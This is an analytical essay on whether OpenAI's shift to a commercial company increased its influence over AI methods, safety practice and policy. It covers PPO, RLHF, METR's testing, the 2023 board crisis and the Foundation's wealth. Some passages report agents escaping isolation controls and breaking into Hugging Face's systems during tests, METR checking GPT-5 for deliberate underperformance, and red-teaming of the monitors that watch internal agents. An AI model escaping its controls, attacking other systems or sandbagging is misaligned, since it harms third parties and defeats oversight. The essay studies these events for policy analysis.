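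PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. After a batch of attempts, the program makes the actions that went well more likely and the others less likely. If it changes too much at once it can lose what it has learned, so PPO limits each change. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let A be how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximises the average of

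min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the program gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 percent likelier in one round. This protection lets it learn from the same batch several times.

The main idea behind PPO, limiting the size of each change, came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Schulman, Levine and colleagues used a more complicated calculation in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). DeepMind's version of PPO performed about as well as the Berkeley method and took much less time, according to *A Concise Introduction to Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2022). OpenAI later used PPO to train its Dota player and ChatGPT, and DeepSeek trained R1 with a modified version. Researchers adopted PPO because it was free and simple, and DeepMind did so when OpenAI had no products to sell.

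Commercial products mattered much more to the later success of OpenAI's work on human preferences. Many goals are hard to write down as a formula. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind therefore showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict the answers by giving each clip a score R, so that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

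e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

The program then learned by trial and error to earn high scores. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) puts the labour for 5,000 comparisons at about five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI until 2020, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that a first attempt to apply it to language models, in mid-2017, did not look promising. He says a team under Geoffrey Irving got it working in 2019, alongside GPT-2, and his own team then improved it until it seemed ready for products. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

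In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic argued that the method was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try. The critic replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023, showed how badly training on examples worked. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

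Training AI on human preferences was already spreading before products made the method famous. Irving had moved to DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained this way, two months before ChatGPT came out. Christiano thinks others would have developed the method anyway. If so, the nonprofit's influence was temporary, because it mainly made the method available sooner.

GPT-2 gave OpenAI influence over safety practice. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the others in May, August and November. Meanwhile, it gave outside researchers access to the larger versions to study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text.

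Other developers noticed OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that Ai2 and the University of Washington released their Grover model in steps and that Hugging Face withheld some of its models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model anyway, partly to show that they could. This account comes from OpenAI, and some of these developers might have been cautious without its example.

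Staged release did not become a rule, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some experts still recommend it, although it is disputed. The paper gives an example of how it can fail from 2022, when Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages and the weights leaked after 12 days.

OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit without products, but it could set this example only because it had a leading model. Its lead was small enough for students to copy the model within months, so OpenAI could influence other developers only by persuading them.

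### Methods and measurements from outside the companies

University researchers have since improved on the method OpenAI developed for learning from preferences. In May 2023 a group at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which needs neither a separate scoring model nor trial and error. The group showed that the score R in the formula above can be replaced with β × log(p/p₀), where p is the probability the model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability its original version gave it, and β is a constant. Developers can then train the model directly to favour the answers people preferred.

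Meta used direct preference optimisation for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, after finding that it needed less compute than PPO and worked better on large models. The Stanford group that developed it had tested it on models of up to about 6 billion parameters, which a small laboratory could easily afford. But the group relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for preference data, which both had released, and used GPT-4 to judge many of the results. Its main models came from EleutherAI. A laboratory can therefore influence methods without a leading model, though it helps a great deal if those who have one share data or model access.

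METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, trains no general models. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR set out to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk that people lose control of the most advanced AI systems.

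METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the human time to each agent's chance of success. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

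Few measurements by any AI company have been as influential as METR's time horizon graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the measure, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Statisticians have also studied it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons were less certain. METR's critics mostly argue about what the graph means for work outside its tests, and can argue in detail because METR publishes much of its data.

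The graph has also reached governments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, the review of evidence that Yoshua Bengio chairs for some 30 countries and several international bodies. About a hundred experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. The review has no legal force, and it is hard to name a law that resulted from it. But it gives officials who cannot judge the research themselves an account that no AI company controls. Brockman had wanted OpenAI to give governments this sort of advice.

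METR, a nonprofit, has probably influenced safety practice most through its staff's 2023 proposal that companies state in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger precautions. Anthropic adopted such a policy that September and credited METR's team, then still part of the Alignment Research Center, with originating the framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks of this kind, and METR has written a guide for companies' own staff to the rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The proposal might have had little effect if a leading company had not adopted it first.

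Governments have built testing bodies of their own. In 2023 the British government gave the task force that became its AI Security Institute £100 million (about $125 million), nearly as much as OpenAI's nonprofit ever raised. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude before release. The institutes had expert staff and some access to classified knowledge about weapons, which few companies could match, but they tested by agreement with the companies and could not stop a release. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has been able since August 2026 to demand access to general models and fine companies that refuse. That power comes from law, so a nonprofit could not have obtained it by training a better model.

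### Access to models and evidence

METR's reports also show how much an outside tester depends on companies. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR needed OpenAI's permission to do this. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). If a company answered dishonestly, METR might not find out.

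METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR explains that it could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, so readers know how much of the assessment they have to take on trust.

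The published conclusions still had an effect. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Anthropic had just told investors that it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. An outsider with access can therefore publicly hold a company to its promises, but the company decides how much evidence the public sees and interprets its own threshold.

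Testers who depend on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to criticise them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly because auditors might otherwise seem at risk of losing access if they shared unflattering results. METR's record suggests that this fear does not always silence testers. It told readers how much Anthropic had redacted, and has published reports on red-teaming (trying to defeat) the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents.

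Outsiders can learn some facts about AI only if the companies that develop it publish them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's graph with figures that OpenAI and Google chose to publish on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the forecasts gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than real work, which must explain part of the gap.

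Other research needs very large models. Christiano hoped to improve on simple human feedback by having AI systems debate each other or break hard questions into parts that people could check. He expected this to start working with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but later concluded that the models would have to be about 100 times larger. Outsiders estimated that Curie had roughly 7 billion parameters, so the research needed a model several times the size of GPT-3. A small nonprofit could not have trained one in 2022. It could have downloaded Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024, so it would have started perhaps two years late. That delay would be serious if the findings were needed before companies built something dangerous, but the laboratory would still have had meaningful influence.

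No outsider has changed public opinion as much as ChatGPT did. Christiano thought people had not realised how good language models already were until ChatGPT suddenly showed them, and that another model, probably GPT-4, would soon have done the same. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. His critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, largely because ChatGPT started a race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates are guesses, but they suggest that the release through which a leading laboratory most influenced the public also sped up a race that OpenAI's founders had wanted to avoid.

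### What a smaller OpenAI would have kept

A donor-funded OpenAI would probably have kept most of its influence over methods. PPO and the first work on human preferences cost little, and the nonprofit could have applied the preference method to GPT-2 in 2019 much as OpenAI did. It would have had fewer chances later, as the best experiments began to require larger models. But Stanford's success in 2023 shows that a group with a small budget could still produce good ideas about training. The nonprofit would also have lacked customers, whose requests OpenAI used to adapt the method for ChatGPT, so another company would have had to turn the method into a product.

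With $160 million a year, OpenAI would have stayed at the frontier until about the spring of 2023, and until then it could have influenced safety practice by setting examples in how it released models. With the $35 million that donors actually gave, it would have lost that ability around mid-2021. Once it fell behind, other companies would have had little reason to copy its release practices, and it could have influenced them mainly as METR does, by testing their models and proposing standards.

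Continuing to train its own models might have made this harder. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from other AI developers, and a donor-funded OpenAI would have been one of them, even if its models were two years behind. To get the access METR has, it might have had to stop competing, or at least keep its testers strictly separate from the people who trained its models. Its staff would have been well suited to the work. METR's founder and Christiano both learned how leading models are built by working at OpenAI when it was near the frontier, but a nonprofit that fell behind would gradually have lost that experience.

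The smaller OpenAI might have done nearly as well with governments as the company, or better. It would have known less about the newest models, but officials would have had less reason to suspect its advice. METR has become a partner of the British institute and an adviser to the European AI Office without training any general models. But the smaller OpenAI could not have surprised the public with a product, and it would have had no real say over when the most capable models came out. The commercial company therefore had a small advantage in methods and policy advice and a very large one in decisions about release.

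## How OpenAI has used the influence it gained

Critics expected investors' money to weaken the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, crowd out safety work and make the company lobby for its own products. OpenAI's conduct since 2019 gives each prediction some support, but only conduct caused by commercial interests counts against the decision to take investment. A donor-funded laboratory would also have faced competition, perhaps under the same leaders, so conduct that can be explained by competition or one person's character is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done as a charity. Commercial interests and competition are hard to separate, though, because ChatGPT made the competition fiercer.

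### The dismissal and return of Altman

By November 2023, the nonprofit's board had lost three members that year, leaving six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora. Any four of them could remove a director without notice. Wang reports that Sutskever testified he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and had spent months gathering evidence of deception and poor management.

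On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and D'Angelo removed Altman with a few minutes' warning. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

On Saturday, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Instead of reinstating Altman, the board hired Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch, as chief executive.

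On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new research group, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. By Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again. Of the directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. A law firm's inquiry concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published no written report of the inquiry.

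McCauley explained the directors' reasons in a recorded deposition at the 2026 trial. She said they had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour. According to The Mendocino Voice, she also testified that doubts were growing about whether the board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm. After the dismissal, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

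Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He called his removal an "incredible betrayal". Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said that Microsoft had wanted to stabilise OpenAI and had planned to hire its staff if necessary. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said outside the courtroom that Microsoft had been instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new board.

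The directors removed Altman in a dispute about his honesty, which any charity's board might have faced, and not to stop a particular product or deal. These events are therefore an imperfect test of whether the nonprofit could overrule commercial interests, but they do show that it could not enforce a decision that investors and staff both opposed. Commercial pressure best explains why the board lost. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so it could credibly offer the entire staff jobs continuing the same work. Employees also had shares to protect. A donor-funded laboratory might still have lost many of its researchers to Google over such a dismissal, but no single company would have been so well placed to hire them all.

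### What the nonprofit received from its deals

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, criticised how the nonprofit had bargained with investors. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and obtained a larger claim on OpenAI's future revenue, which the 2025 restructuring changed again. Schizer said that both times the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it got in return, and he doubted the deals were fair to it.

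John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, called Schizer's testimony repeatedly mistaken and, in places, flatly wrong. He said Schizer had offered some opinions without quantitative analysis, and that he could not understand how Schizer had reached one conclusion. OpenAI also says independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's directors in 2025, and that the board approved the terms unanimously.

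Coates was right that Schizer had no valuation of his own, but that does not establish that the nonprofit got a fair price. Suppose, to simplify, that the 2019 caps on investors' returns added up to $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit received only the value above that sum. If the company were eventually worth V, the nonprofit would get V − $1 trillion under the old terms and 0.26 × V with its present stake. The old terms are better for the nonprofit only if V is above about $1.35 trillion. At $800 billion, it would get nothing under the old terms and $208 billion under the new ones. At $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones.

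The nonprofit therefore gave up a claim that would have paid enormously if AGI made OpenAI extremely profitable, and received one that also pays in more ordinary circumstances. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how likely those enormous profits were, and neither expert gave the jury a probability. Commercial pressure best explains the exchange, since the investors of late 2024 had made their money conditional on removing the caps. A nonprofit without investors would never have faced this choice, but it would also have had no valuable claim to give up.

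Other transactions involve companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold personal stakes. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its agreement with California's attorney general, lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares. It also cites a court filing that puts Altman's stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These contracts may be fair, and the review does not show that OpenAI overpaid. Remaining a charity would not have prevented this kind of conflict of interest. In 2016 the nonprofit was already paying researchers partly in shares of Altman's and Musk's other companies, although far less money was involved.

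### Safety teams and safeguards

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike said the team had been struggling for compute. At the end of that year OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team, where Rosie Campbell worked. OpenAI let members of the two teams look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would have let her continue her work.

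The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists the later closures of the Mission Alignment team and the Preparedness team, which studied dangerous capabilities. But counting closed teams is a poor way to measure safety work, because a company can move the same people into its research groups and have them do more of it there. Leike's complaint about compute is better evidence. OpenAI could use its chips to train new models, serve customers or test safety methods, and it gave his team less compute than the team thought it needed. Commercial demands probably explain part of that shortage. Individuals also had a lot to do with the end of Superalignment, since its two leaders had left and one of them had tried to remove the chief executive.

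Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment and is now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that the company was deeply committed to safety. He recalled telling Musk at the farewell meeting in 2018 that a race to build AGI would be unsafe. Musk called him a jackass, and Achiam's colleagues later gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". The exchange happened at the nonprofit, so it is better evidence about the nonprofit than about the company Achiam was defending.

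OpenAI also points to its written procedures. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for each dangerous capability, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the nonprofit's board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It admits that a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

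These procedures did not prevent a serious failure in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that had organised BigScience. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

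OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring every reinforcement learning run that used tools, for models at or above a certain capability. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models.

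This pause is evidence against the view that investors make restraint impossible. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it, since customers do not want a supplier whose agents attack other companies, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Competition is a clearer limit on restraint. The Rundown AI (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. A nonprofit trying to stay at the frontier would have been tempted to write a similar exception. If it had fallen behind, it would have needed the exception less because its models would have been less dangerous.

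### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). A week later, it called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI gave no details of what each researcher had done.

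The researchers told their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different cases:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says that OpenAI was still writing the rules for such work and that he tried to follow them. OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
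- Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that senior leaders knew about the work and that he removed sensitive details from whatever he shared.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

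Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. That could be true of him and Korbak, whose jobs involved telling outsiders things that a company might prefer to keep private. It doesn't fit Wang's case well, because she says the trouble began with a computer account and had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI's explanation is just as hard to accept, since the company has not disclosed its evidence.

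Korbak and colleagues also write that until their dismissal, staff could disagree openly and OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. As former employees with a grievance, they had little reason to flatter the company, so their account is good evidence that seven years of investment had not ended open debate there.

They feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to restrict outside testers. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI thus continued to work with METR after the dismissals, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat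 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and finds it plausible that the pilot meets a separate commitment OpenAI had made under a White House accord.

Altman made his promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic, so in this case competition led OpenAI to offer more openness. No single explanation for the dismissals is well supported. Commercial secrecy may have played a part, but a charity with leading models would have had secrets too, as Sutskever foresaw in 2016. The executives' judgement about whom to trust probably mattered at least as much.

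### What OpenAI has asked of governments

In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of such models, and said the federal government should set the rules. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53, the state's existing AI safety law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

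The company has also spent money on campaigns. In late 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure to protect children who use chatbots, and OpenAI responded with a competing measure. The two sides agreed on a joint version in January 2026, which other advocates said would shield AI companies from liability. OpenAI and Common Sense Media later put that version on hold and turned to the state legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and as of April 2026 was its only funder. Some organisations the coalition asked for support said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they learned about the funding.

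This is the clearest case of commercial pressure in OpenAI's political record. A laboratory with no consumer chatbot would have had no liability to limit and no reason to write a rival ballot measure. Brockman's political giving is harder to classify, because he gave as an individual but also owns a very large stake in OpenAI. In 2025 he helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI.

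In 2026 OpenAI took a position on slowing AI development that went against its immediate commercial interest. In June Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if safety work needed time to catch up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The next month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and Semafor reports that the company backed the statement too.

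Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Pachocki argued in September that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). By October OpenAI had published detailed proposals on cybersecurity but had only promised proposals on pacing.

Competition explains these requests better than commercial motives do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, so each has a reason to want a rule that binds the others. A nonprofit at the frontier would have had the same reason to ask for a common rule, and its founders would have approved. A sceptic may suspect that the leaders also want to keep newcomers out. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta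 was trying to catch up, argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Even so, the requests are the best support in OpenAI's record for the influence argument, although they had not yet produced a binding limit on development. Governments have more reason to listen when a company that could go faster asks for a limit.

### The Foundation's wealth

On 1 December 2026 The New York Times reported that the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. Of this, $140.2 billion was shares in the company and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the article. The nonprofit had begun 2025 with about $14 million. It had done little since 2019, when its expenses fell to $3.3 million, and it received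 $4,433 in donations in 2024, according to Claw Times (2026).

The Foundation has so far spent very little of this wealth. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, less than the laboratory had spent in 2018. Nearly all of it came from a fund for community groups, which will receive another $50 million in 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reports that in March the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion within a year. By December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. One billion dollars is 0.6 percent of its assets. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion over a longer period for health research and for helping society withstand the risks of AI.

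The value of the Foundation's shares is the strongest evidence that the nonprofit gained from the 2019 change. If the shares lost 99 percent of their value, it would still have about $1.7 billion, twelve times what donors gave it in its years as a laboratory. A donor-funded OpenAI lucky enough to raise $160 million a year would have collected about $1.4 billion between 2018 and 2026, and would have spent most of it on computers and salaries. The cause of the gain is also unusually clear, because the shares would not exist without investors and customers. Commercial success therefore explains the Foundation's wealth, and here it counts in OpenAI's favour.

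At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson, who valued the stake at $200 billion, asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept the nonprofit from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. Neither discussed the parts of the mission that don't depend on money, such as holding back a model when a rival is about to release one. The share price reflects the profits investors expect, and it would rise just as much if those profits came from hurried releases or weaker laws. The Foundation could use its money to repair some of the resulting harm, but a large grant for Alzheimer's research, however valuable, is not evidence that the company builds AI safely.

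The conditions that California and Delaware imposed in October 2025 are meant to keep the company's conduct in line with the mission. According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, the company must put safety ahead of shareholders' interests, share the nonprofit's mission, and give the nonprofit access to its research, intellectual property and staff. It must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance. The agreement with California gave the Foundation a year to add another director who does not sit on the company's board.

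The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. His work on human preferences and outside testing qualifies him well to question the company about safety. Critics saw the appointment as an attempt to improve OpenAI's image after the Hugging Face incident. The leaders chose whom to appoint and when, but the law required them to appoint someone. The attorneys general could insist on this only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board as well. Christiano may attend that board's meetings but cannot vote.
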